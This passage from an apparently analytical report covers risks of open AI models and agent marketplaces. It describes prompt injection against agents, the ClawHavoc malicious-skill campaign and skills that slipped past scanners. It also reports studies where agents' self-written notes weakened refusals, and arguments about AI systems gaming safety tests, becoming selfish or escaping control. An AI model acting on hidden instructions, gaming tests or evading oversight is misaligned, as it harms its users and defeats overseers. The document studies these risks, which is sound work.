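The metadata study gives a rough idea of how much history the files contain. Using configuration files and tags, Ajibode and colleagues recovered a model's basic type 98 percent of the time, its intended task 91 percent, its method of derivation 83 percent and its licence 74 percent. Inferring a licence differs from inferring the other facts because a licence is permission from the owner, and correctly guessing which licence the owner would have chosen does not give anyone that permission.

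Inspecting a model also recovers little of its training data. A tester can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but can't reconstruct the full collection from the weights or show that something was absent from it. Testing also can't rule out a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the tester never tries. Only the people who trained the model can supply this information, and by 2025 most downloads in the hand-labelled sample went to models whose developers had not made their training data available.

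Other facts were never in the file. Comparing the versions could show that fine-tuning made the pharmacy assistant stop referring people to a pharmacist, but not whether the fine-tuner had read the developer's warning or whether anyone at the pharmacy had asked for test results. A court needs to know both to decide who was negligent. Making companies disclose which models they use, as some have proposed, would help with part of this, because an injured customer could at least find out where to start looking.

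## Marketplaces and networks of AI agents from many developers

An open-weight model produces text or images that a person or program has to act on, while an AI agent acts by itself. An agent's user lets it read files, send messages, spend money or run programs, and can extend its abilities with add-ons written by strangers. The agent may also deal with agents that work for other people.

Each user therefore depends on the security of many developers. The main weakness, described by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*, is that an agent receives its user's instructions and outside material, such as web pages and emails, as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider hides commands in a web page, and the agent may carry them out. This is most dangerous when an agent has access to private data, reads material from outsiders,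 and can send information or take actions elsewhere. An assistant that reads its user's email and pays the bills meets all three conditions. An attacker who takes it over might also use it to pass commands to other people's agents, though Li and colleagues found little research on this.

### How OpenClaw grew

The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot, and it got its current name in late January 2026. According to Li and colleagues, it gained 60,000 GitHub stars in the next four days, and by early March it had more stars than any other software project on the site. By April it had over 3 million monthly users.

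OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, are sets of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with code attached. Users get them from a marketplace called ClawHub, where anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish one. ClawHub had 2,857 skills around the start of February, more than 40,000 in April and about 67,500 by the end of May.

The project grew from one contributor to more than 1,800 by late April, and its management did not keep pace. When it first opened to contributions, it had no steering committee, no security response team and no review of new skills. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and the project announced that a foundation would take over.

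OpenClaw ran with all the permissions of its user's account. It could ask before taking risky actions, but most users told it to stop asking, according to a Microsoft assessment cited by Li and colleagues. Installing a skill could therefore give its author access to nearly everything on the computer.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and disclosed on 1 February that 341 were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers. Their documentation listed another program for users to install first, and that program stole passwords, cryptocurrency and other private data.

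*ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese security company, dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. By 5 February, Antiy had found 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's history, including many that ClawHub had already removed. Two of the 12 accounts behind these packages had published 90 percent of them.

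*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that each attempt in the campaign took the attackers only the time needed to prepare a package, and that ClawHub couldn't tell their accounts from those of honest newcomers because it didn't verify anyone's identity. The attackers also inflated the malicious skills' download counts and ratings, which users rely on when choosing skills.

Someone who picked five skills at random on the day of Koi's audit would have had about a 47 percent chance of getting at least one that was malicious. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than twice as many as in the audit, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12 percent to less than 8 percent.

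Other estimates vary widely. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a study that found 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills, or about 2 percent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17 percent in the first few weeks. Security flaws were more common than malicious code, and an audit cited in *SoK* (2026) found at least one flaw in 36.8 percent of skills.

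Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. But OpenClaw itself says that malware publishers targeted ClawHub immediately, and that skills' poor reputation is "earned". The number of victims is unknown. Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious skills that were still online, but the campaign had inflated its download counts, and not everyone who downloads a skill follows its instructions.

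### What ClawHub changed

By 3 February, maintainers had manually removed the malicious skills they knew about. Steinberger also added a feature that hides any skill reported by three different users. This takes little effort to run, but someone with three accounts could use it to hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

ClawHub then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus programs, as Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* on 9 February. It approved skills that looked harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It repeated the scan every day. In its announcement, OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can use ordinary language to instruct an agent to do harm, and those instructions may match no known virus.

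Unit 42 looked for malicious skills that had got past these checks between February and May, and found five. Two installed programs that steal data from Mac users, and tricked people in the same way as the original campaign. A third delivered the same malware as the early campaigns but evaded the scanners. A fourth steered users' financial questions towards products that paid its publisher a commission. A fifth had the agents that installed it pool their users' cryptocurrency, so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before the public launch. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand and lose money, even if they had never used OpenClaw. Unit 42 doesn't report how much anyone lost, and it isn't possible to tell from five cases how many others there were. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

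Since June, each new version of a skill has gone through three scanners before publication. One is VirusTotal, another looks for dangerous patterns in code, and the third, from NVIDIA, looks for risks in the instructions and permissions. An AI model then uses the results and the publisher's history to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. Users also get a card that describes where the skill came from and what it can do.

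*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) reports the verdicts on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May. The AI reviewer judged 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent (206 skills) malicious. The scanners rarely agreed, mostly because they look for different things. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82 percent were flagged by only one. VirusTotal flagged 73 percent of the skills the AI reviewer judged malicious and NVIDIA's scanner flagged 7 percent, but NVIDIA's flagged far more of the suspicious ones than VirusTotal did.

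Koi's 12 percent isn't comparable with the later figure of 0.3 percent, which leaves out skills that ClawHub had already removed and relies on automated verdicts. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say that they did not set out to estimate how common malicious skills are. Li and colleagues conclude that the marketplace is becoming riskier faster than its management is improving. They compare the 12 percent with an April estimate that 36 percent of skills were open to prompt injection, but concede that the two figures measure different things. So it is still unclear whether ClawHub is becoming safer or more dangerous.

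### Harm without a malicious agent

A scanner can look for malicious skills, but agents can also do harm together when each one works as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides such failures into three kinds:

- Miscoordination happens when agents want the same outcome but fail to achieve it. For example, two self-driving cars might both try to make way for an ambulance and block it instead.
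- Conflict happens when agents want different things and do damage by pursuing them.
- Collusion happens when agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high.

Developers can miscoordinate too. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how a large, AI-assisted rewrite of OpenClaw broke many existing skills at once, including harmless ones that nobody meant to break. This happened because OpenClaw had given skill developers no stable rules for connecting to the platform.

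*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) illustrates conflict with an imagined Friday evening in 2027, when competing AI booking systems reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a town has 300 restaurant tables, and 240 parties want to eat out, each with its own agent. A dinner is worth 10 to a party, and a second booking is worth 1 more because it lets the party choose at the last minute.

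The first 60 agents to make a second booking harm nobody, because the town has 60 spare tables. But if all 240 agents try to book twice, the first 150 take all 300 tables. The other 90 parties then have nowhere to eat, even though 150 of the booked tables will go unused.

Each party now has a 62.5 percent chance of an evening worth 11, for an expected value of about 6.9. If every agent had booked only once, each party would have been sure of an evening worth 10. But if only one agent stops double-booking, its user loses the extra 1 and gains nothing, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer who tested 60 of these agents together would have missed the problem, because every customer would have been satisfied.

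Restaurants could solve the problem by charging more than 1 for each unused booking. If they overbook instead, some parties will arrive with a reservation and find no table.

The restaurant example is hypothetical, but Trivedi and colleagues cite research on real and simulated markets. In simulations, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading contributed to a fall in US share prices that largely reversed within minutes.

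The Cooperative AI Foundation's report also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency and weaknesses in multi-agent security. Several of them are harder to manage in an open ecosystem. An agent usually can't inspect a stranger's agent or find out whose interests it serves. An agent's promise means little if its owner can delete the agent and start again under a new name. When thousands of agents use the same base model or popular skill, one flaw can make them all fail together.

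Emergent agency means that a group of agents has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone.

### Dangerous abilities spread across many agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, might first appear as a network of agents. Individual agents are good at some tasks and poor at others. For most jobs, a specialised agent is cheaper to use than the most powerful general model, so developers have a reason to build specialists. Once agents can find and hire one another, one agent could plan a project while others search for information, write code and check the results. The network could then do things that no single agent can.

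Nobody would have decided to build the network as a whole, and testing each agent separately would not reveal what the agents could do together. A safeguard can also fail if it depends on the agent seeing the whole task. For example, an agent that refuses to plan an attack might still complete a harmless-looking part of it for another agent.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that agents' abilities can combine in this way. In *The Wealth of Agents*, Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) used AI models to simulate developers, because an experiment with real ones was impractical. None of the specialised agents these developers built scored above 35 percent on a test of general assistant tasks, but together the agents scored 70 percent. The median general-purpose agent scored 12 points lower, even though the developers of general-purpose agents each had several times the budget of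 a specialist's developer.

In another test, an agent that scored 19 percent by itself raised a network's score from 40 to 53 percent. This is a problem for marginal-risk assessments, because testing the agent alone would not have shown how much it could add to a network.

But the specialists ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, so some of them probably scored poorly because their tools and instructions were narrow, not because the underlying models were weak. The experiment therefore doesn't show that many small open models can match a frontier model. On a test made up entirely of web searches, the network sometimes did worse than single agents and cost more. The tests also didn't measure dangerous abilities.

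Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deal with one another inside controlled markets, which operators could seal off from the outside world or connect to it through monitored channels. Each agent would have an identity tied to a responsible owner and a reputation it could lose. Agents would pay for the harm they cause others, as factories do under a pollution tax. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would stop activity that looked dangerous, and human overseers could inspect the records and intervene.

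The charge for unused restaurant bookings is a simple version of this. It works because a restaurant can easily see that a table is empty. Pricing an agent's contribution to a cyber attack would be much harder. The paper also doesn't test its design. People who run open-weight agents on their own computers could avoid the market, and they would have a reason to join only if enough useful agents and customers refused to deal with anyone outside it.

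### Open contribution, central review and staged trust

Agent marketplaces face a simpler version of this design problem when they decide who may publish an add-on. ClawHub began by letting almost anyone publish. This takes the platform little effort and gets new skills to users quickly, but users have to judge for themselves whether each skill is safe. Koi argues that once a marketplace has more than 2,000 skills, manual review can't keep up, and an ordinary user has far less time and expertise than a reviewer.

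ClawHub has since moved towards central review, which has its own drawbacks. According to the figures in *ClawHub Security Signals*, if ClawHub had blocked every skill that any of its three scanners flagged, it would have blocked 53 percent of all skills, including 37 percent of those the AI reviewer classified as clean. It would still have missed 50 of the 206 skills the reviewer classified as malicious. If it had blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would have blocked just 468.

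This is why ClawHub uses an AI model to weigh the evidence, which takes millions of tokens. Human reviewers might be more accurate, but at 15 minutes per skill, one person working full time would need more than three years to review the 25,504 suspicious skills. Central review also creates a single point of failure, because a malicious skill that passes has the marketplace's approval and can reach every user. A skill can also change after it passes. For example, the publisher of the financial advice skill that Unit 42 found could change which products the skill recommended after people had installed it.

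With staged trust, anyone can publish, but newcomers face limits until they have built a good record. For example, a marketplace might let a new account publish only three skills in its first month. The 12 accounts that Antiy identified could then have published 36 skills in that time instead of 1,184. To publish all of them, the attackers would have needed about 395 accounts. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how hard it would have been for them to get that many accounts.

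ClawHub's graded verdicts are a step in this direction, because users can treat a suspicious skill with more caution than a clean one. But the verdicts don't limit what a skill can do once installed. Li and colleagues cite the security company CertiK's recommendation that each skill declare what it needs access to, as phone apps do. If the platform enforced those declarations, a new weather skill could get the user's location but not their passwords.

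Staged trust slows down honest newcomers and favours established publishers. Attackers can also behave well until they have earned trust, or steal an account that already has it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how an attacker stole the publishing credentials of a trusted maintainer of Axios, a software library, and used them to release a malicious version that affected OpenClaw installations.

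Honest publishers also make mistakes. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling a television, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, that ClawHub marked as suspicious. The skill worked as described, but it could also take commands through channels that were not fully disclosed and had no clear access controls. Even trusted publishers' skills should therefore get only the permissions they need, so that a mistake or a stolen account does less damage.

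## Selection among copied and modified systems

A marketplace can remove a bad skill, but it has less control over which of the remaining skills people copy. Selection favours whatever people copy most, even if nobody intends that result, and some researchers expect this selection to make AI systems more dangerous over time.

### The conditions and the arithmetic

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for selection in 1970:

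- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Inheritance: new members resemble the ones they came from.
- Unequal copying: some variants leave more copies than others.

The conditions for natural selection do not require genes, so they can apply to AI models. Models differ in how readily they refuse requests, a fine-tuned model usually keeps much of its parent's behaviour, and the number of derivatives per model ranges from none to thousands.

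The Price equation, which George Price published in the same year, gives the size of the resulting change. Let z be a trait, such as how permissive a model is, and w the number of copies a model leaves. A bar marks an average, and Δz is the difference between a model's copies and the model itself. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

The average value of a trait in a population changes through selection and transmission. The selection term, which contains the covariance, is large when models with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term is large when copies tend to differ from their originals in the same direction, with each original weighted by its number of copies.

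Suppose a permissive variant makes up 10 percent of models and leaves 1.5 copies per round, while every other model leaves one. If z is 1 for permissive models and 0 for the rest, the covariance between z and the number of copies is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045, and the average number of copies is 1.05. With perfect copying, the permissive share rises by 0.045/1.05, or 4.3 percentage points, in the first round. It reaches about 46 percent after 5 rounds and 86.5 percent after 10.

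This assumes that the copies replace the originals. If the originals stay in use too, as open models can, the permissive group grows 2.5-fold each round while the rest doubles, and its share reaches only 51 percent after 10 rounds. Imperfect copying can also stop the takeover. If copies do replace the originals, but one in five copies of a permissive model has its safeguards restored, the transmission term becomes negative and the permissive share levels off at 40 percent.

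The equation also doesn't explain why people copy a model. A permissive model might spread because it is fast or cheap, in which case a fast, cheap model with good safeguards could replace it. The figure of 1.5 is invented, and the counts of altered models on Hugging Face aren't enough to estimate the real value, because they don't show how often people copy similar unaltered models.

### From selection to selfishness

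The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine the best-known argument that selection will make AI dangerous, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published in 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ in their goals and abilities.
2. Developers will base new systems on earlier ones, so traits will carry over.
3. Companies and governments will copy some systems more than others, and will favour the most effective.
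4. Competition will be so intense that it undermines developers' efforts to keep these systems safe.
5. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Cooperation evolves mainly between relatives or between parties who can repay each other, and people will have little to offer AI systems that are far more capable than they are.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and people may lose control of them.

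Here, a system is selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. For example, a company may keep using a system mainly because switching it off would disrupt the business. A system that becomes hard to replace in this way will outlast one that is easier to replace.

The claims about variation, inheritance and unequal copying are easy to accept, but they are also true of cars and web browsers, so the argument for danger depends on the claims about competition and selfishness. As evidence on competition, Hendrycks cites the move from rule-based programs, which engineers could inspect, to deep learning systems, whose abilities are hard to predict. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but not choosing systems that work against their users.

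### Inheritance among 1.86 million models

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for inheritance among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They drew family trees from the links that uploaders declare between a model and its parent. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models across five generations. The base model has 18 direct descendants, 5 fine-tuned and 13 compressed. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

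Laufer and colleagues measured how alike two models are by comparing the tags and other details on their Hugging Face pages, counting terms that are rare across the site more heavily. They found the same overall pattern when they repeated the comparison with other text measures and with the models' documentation. They did not compare the models' weights or behaviour.

Models from the same family were much more alike than randomly chosen pairs. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. If the changes were random, the two siblings would differ more from each other than from the parent, because the difference between them would include the changes made to both. Different people must therefore be making similar changes to their copies.

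Licences, for example, differed between parent and child in 15 percent of 320,065 pairs. Laufer and colleagues put the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched these changes, and 84 percent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Restrictive licences, such as Google's for Gemma and several of Meta's for Llama, come early in the order, and more permissive ones, such as Apache 2.0, tend to come later. The Gemma licence prohibits some uses, including making sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence. Its most common replacements, Apache 2.0 and MIT, contain no such conditions.

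Laufer and colleagues note that these changes may breach the original licence, and suggest that uploaders are drawn to openness more than they fear legal action. Carelessness could produce the same pattern if many uploaders choose the licence they know best.

A parent model's documentation page is also about twice as long as its child's on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derivatives' pages contain wording that indicates software generated them. A short page that links to the parent's warnings may be good enough, but an automatically generated page is unlikely to describe risks that fine-tuning introduced.

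All of these changes belong to the transmission term of the Price equation because they are differences between parent models and their children. They would occur even if every model had the same number of descendants. Measuring the selection term would require checking whether models with permissive licences or thin documentation leave more descendants than otherwise similar models. Copying on Hugging Face is unequal, and the image model FLUX.1-dev has the most direct descendants of any model in the study, but it could easily be popular because of the quality of its images.

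The study also did not measure anything like selfishness, or even how often a model refuses requests. A model with a permissive licence may refuse just as many requests as its parent. The family trees are therefore good evidence that descriptions are inherited and drift in consistent directions, but almost no evidence for Hendrycks's conclusion.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent's behaviour can also change without fine-tuning. Some agents write themselves short notes on how they completed a task and look up the relevant ones when they get a similar task. The model's weights stay the same, but the notes become part of its instructions.

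In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes agents less safe. They had agents based on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, either on websites or in a simulated household. They then gave the agents harmful requests from three benchmarks. BrowserART and the part of Agent-SafetyBench they used test web agents, while SafeAgentBench tests household agents. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, before and after the agents had notes, with higher rates meaning less safe agents.

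| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
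| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of about 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. GPT-4o scored the results, and Zhao and colleagues report that its judgments closely match human ones.

Longer instructions alone can make a model behave worse, so the researchers also ran a control that replaced the notes with the same amount of extra instruction text. When agents gathered notes as they worked, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37 to 51 percent, but with the extra text it rose only to 38 percent, so the content of the notes seems to be responsible. Giving agents more notes at a time made them even less safe.

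Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the newly unsafe responses they examined by hand to the fact that the notes describe how to finish a task but not when to refuse one. But on the household benchmark, 18 to 39 percent of these cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the notes helped the agent format its commands correctly, which made it more competent but not necessarily less cautious.

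When agents kept adding notes during use, the attack success rate rose early and then levelled off, and no model returned to its original rate. Safety declined further in longer runs of more than 800 steps. Some agents also learned from harmful tasks. Notes about carrying out these tasks made them even less safe. Notes about refusing the tasks improved safety but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

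These experiments are better evidence of declining safeguards than the family trees, because they measure behaviour. They don't demonstrate selection, since nobody copied one agent more than another. Selection could begin if users shared their agents' notes and preferred notes from the agents that completed the most tasks. This is plausible because strangers already share written instructions as skills on ClawHub. GPT-4o and Claude also became less safe, so the problem isn't limited to open models.

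### Whether small losses compound

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that losses too small to notice in one generation of agents can become serious over many. In their example, an agent that loses 1 percent of its safety compliance per generation has lost 40 percent after 50 generations. The arithmetic is correct if each generation loses 1 percent of what remains, because 0.99^50 is about 0.605.

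But the example assumes that the loss is the same every time and that nothing ever restores what is lost. Suppose instead that after each loss, developers or users recover 5 percent of the total lost so far. The loss is then about 15 percent after 50 generations and never exceeds 16 percent.

Lin and colleagues expect little recovery because of what they call a capability ratchet. They argue that agents almost never give up a capability they have acquired, because selection favours the more capable variant. However, an agent can regain a safeguard without losing a capability, for instance if its developer trains it to refuse certain uses. People also remove capabilities, as ClawHub did when it deleted malicious skills. A steady 1 percent loss also fits the experiments by Zhao and colleagues poorly, because most of the decline came early and notes about refusals partly reversed it.

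For open models, 50 generations is also a long time. Granite's family tree has five generations, and a loss of 1 percent in each would add up to about 5 percent. Fine-tuners can start again from a new base model whenever a developer releases one. Agents that revise their notes after every task could go through 50 rounds much faster.

Open models can lose their safeguards all at once, as the altered models that Tech Against Terrorism tested did. This is the bigger problem with applying the compounding argument to them, because no gradual process is needed to explain such a loss, and monitoring for small declines wouldn't prevent it.

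### Breeding instead of natural selection

The strongest reply to Hendrycks is that people choose which AI systems to copy. Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the breeding of dogs. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. An animal that puts its own survival first usually leaves more offspring in the wild, but it may leave no offspring when people control breeding.

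Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Hendrycks shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which selective breeding also meets, but his prediction that AI will become selfish relies on selection being blind. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated as long as people control its reproduction by deciding which systems to develop, copy and release. For example, GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild.

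This reply doesn't require breeders to understand how their animals work. Farmers improved crops and livestock for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes produced unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties. The inner workings of AI models are also poorly understood, which makes mistakes more likely but doesn't by itself favour selfishness.

Developers, like breeders, can select only for traits they can observe. If they keep the models that do best on safety tests, they may end up with models that have learned to recognise tests, even if none of those models had a selfish goal to begin with. Boudry and Friederich answer a related objection, that an intelligent system might realise what its developers are selecting for and pretend to be obedient. They reply that a system would need to be selfish already to have a reason to pretend, so the objection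 assumes what it is meant to prove. Their reply works against an argument based on natural selection alone, but it does not rule out models learning to recognise tests because developers select on test results.

Boudry and Friederich concede that domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power. They call this going feral, by analogy with domestic animals that escape and breed on their own.

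Their reply therefore defeats the claim that competition is bound to produce selfish AI, but the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

### Who does the selecting

A closed developer can act much like a single breeder. It decides which versions to train further and which to retire. In an open ecosystem, selection happens in many places, and the people doing it want different things:

- Developers choose which models to publish, and fine-tuners choose which of them to build on.
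- Redistributors choose what to repackage, although some convert nearly everything they find.
- Hosts and registries choose what to remove and what to offer by default.
- Application builders and users choose what to run.

Some of these choices have much more influence than others. The registry that made altered models easy to install, for example, could shift the mix of models in use more by changing its default than thousands of individual users could. A redistributor who converts every model leaves their shares unchanged, because the covariance in the Price equation is zero if every model gets the same number of copies.

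People still control the copying of open models, but that control has passed from the original developer to thousands of others. A developer who regrets a release can't stop them from copying the model or its descendants. This will probably produce a mixture of models, because businesses that want reliable assistants will favour obedient ones, while criminals will favour ones that help with crime. Even if obedient models make up 95 percent of use, the rest can do a great deal of damage, so the average obedience of the models in use is a poor guide to harm.

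Boudry and Friederich note that open-source developers borrow freely from one another, which mixes lineages and weakens the comparison with natural selection. Borrowing also lets a harmful trait spread between models that don't share a parent. The one-command program for removing refusals gave the same trait to models from many unrelated families within months.

They also point out that air travel became safer under competition, helped by regulators and by passengers who cared about safety. But passengers choose their airline and bear the risk of a crash themselves, whereas much of the harm from a model without refusals falls on people who didn't choose it.

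### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that small advances in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and government until people can't get it back. This could happen without a sudden breakthrough and without any AI system becoming selfish or hostile.

In this argument, institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work at lower cost, companies that keep their human staff lose business to those that don't. Workers then have less income and bargaining power. A government that raises most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who also have less money and influence to resist with. Losing influence in one area, such as the economy, makes people more likely to lose it in others, such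 as government.

The domestication reply doesn't resolve this, because every AI system involved could be doing exactly what its owner asked. As with the restaurant bookings, choices that make sense for each participant can produce an outcome few of them want.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two scenarios of this kind, including the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and observes that both assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That combination is far from certain. People who lose their jobs buy less, which could reduce the revenue that pays for new AI systems, and they can vote for restrictions while their votes still count. The scenario becomes more plausible if AI companies can earn enough from one another and from governments to keep growing without those customers.

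Openness alone wouldn't cause any of this. AI would also have to do most jobs well and cheaply, employers who kept human workers would have to lose out to competitors, and governments would have to fail to share the gains or protect people's political power. All of that could happen with only a handful of closed models.

Openness could still affect how fast it happens. Free models make it cheaper to replace workers, and a government that wanted to slow the process would have to regulate thousands of users instead of a few companies. But open models also let people and small firms own AI systems instead of renting them from a few powerful companies, which could help them keep some economic influence. How much this helps depends on who owns the chips, since free weights are little use to people who can't afford to run them.

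## What other lightly regulated technology markets show

Open AI models are too new to show whether they improve or degrade over decades. Some older technologies have longer records and also reached many people before governments had rules for them.

Steamboats and patent medicines are the usual examples of markets that needed regulation. A list of such disasters would prove little, because people remember the technologies that hurt them and forget most of the ones that turned out fine. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, examines three cases that went differently. The early Internet did well under light control, geneticists restrained themselves in the 1970s, and the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, with poor results.

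Vermeer picked technologies that differ from one another and whose governance influential people already wanted to copy for AI. This is a sensible way to check those people's arguments, but it can't show how often light regulation works. His fourth case, nuclear technology, doesn't help with that question because governments controlled it from the start. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. It argues that an analogy can inform policy despite the common objection that the two technologies are too different.

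### Steamboat boilers

The steamboats on the Mississippi and other western rivers had high-pressure boilers, which sometimes exploded. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) estimated how often this happened for every mile that passengers and crew travelled, in the first draft of a paper called *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*. Multiplying their yearly rates by their distances gives these totals:

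| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1837, before any federal law | 76 | 658 | 26 | 223 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 151 | 1,557 | 9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 47 | 578 | 2.3 | 28 |

Between the first two periods, the death rate per mile fell by more than half, but the number of deaths more than doubled because traffic grew so much. Someone who only counted deaths in 1852 would have concluded that steamboats were becoming more dangerous, even though each mile of travel had become safer. Counts of AI incidents can likewise rise with use even when the risk per use is falling.

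The table leaves out 1838, when 14 explosions killed 282 people. The worst, on the *Moselle* near Cincinnati that April, killed 151 and led to the first federal safety law. The law barred anyone with an interest in making engines or boilers from serving as an inspector. But inspectors' only income was the $5 that boat owners paid them per inspection, and the law didn't say what a safe boiler was. Many inspectors barely looked at the boilers, and even a careful look was essentially useless without a pressure test. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

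Explosions per mile fell by more than half between 1838 and 1839, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of this law in a statistical analysis that accounted for the existing trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. They didn't publish that part of their analysis, so readers can't check it, but the result is believable because the inspections were weak.

Much of the long-term improvement in steamboat safety came from small changes that mechanics and builders made to the machinery. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level then fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. In the years just before 1852, many boats were fitted with a pump that kept working at the dock. Builders also replaced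 cast iron with wrought iron at the ends of the boilers and added better gauges.

Research helped too, though slowly. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler turned into hydrogen, which then exploded. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings, because the Institute published the report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. The Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts, but not until 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have done more for safety than regulation did, but their statistics don't separate the effect of research from that of the mechanics' own improvements.

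In August 1852, Congress passed a second law that fixed most of the flaws in the first. The government now paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also license engineers and order changes at any time. A passenger boat could not get its papers until it met the requirements. Western boat owners had wanted the government to pay for inspections, and they also pushed for engineers to be licensed. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have freed owners from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each could save money by hiring unqualified engineers.

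The rate of explosions fell by 72 percent between 1852 and 1853. Langlois and colleagues' two statistical models, which allow for the existing trend, imply that the law reduced explosions by about 65 and 80 percent. When they pretended that the law had started in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, which makes coincidence less likely. However, the new pumps, which had spread shortly before, may have caused some of the decline.

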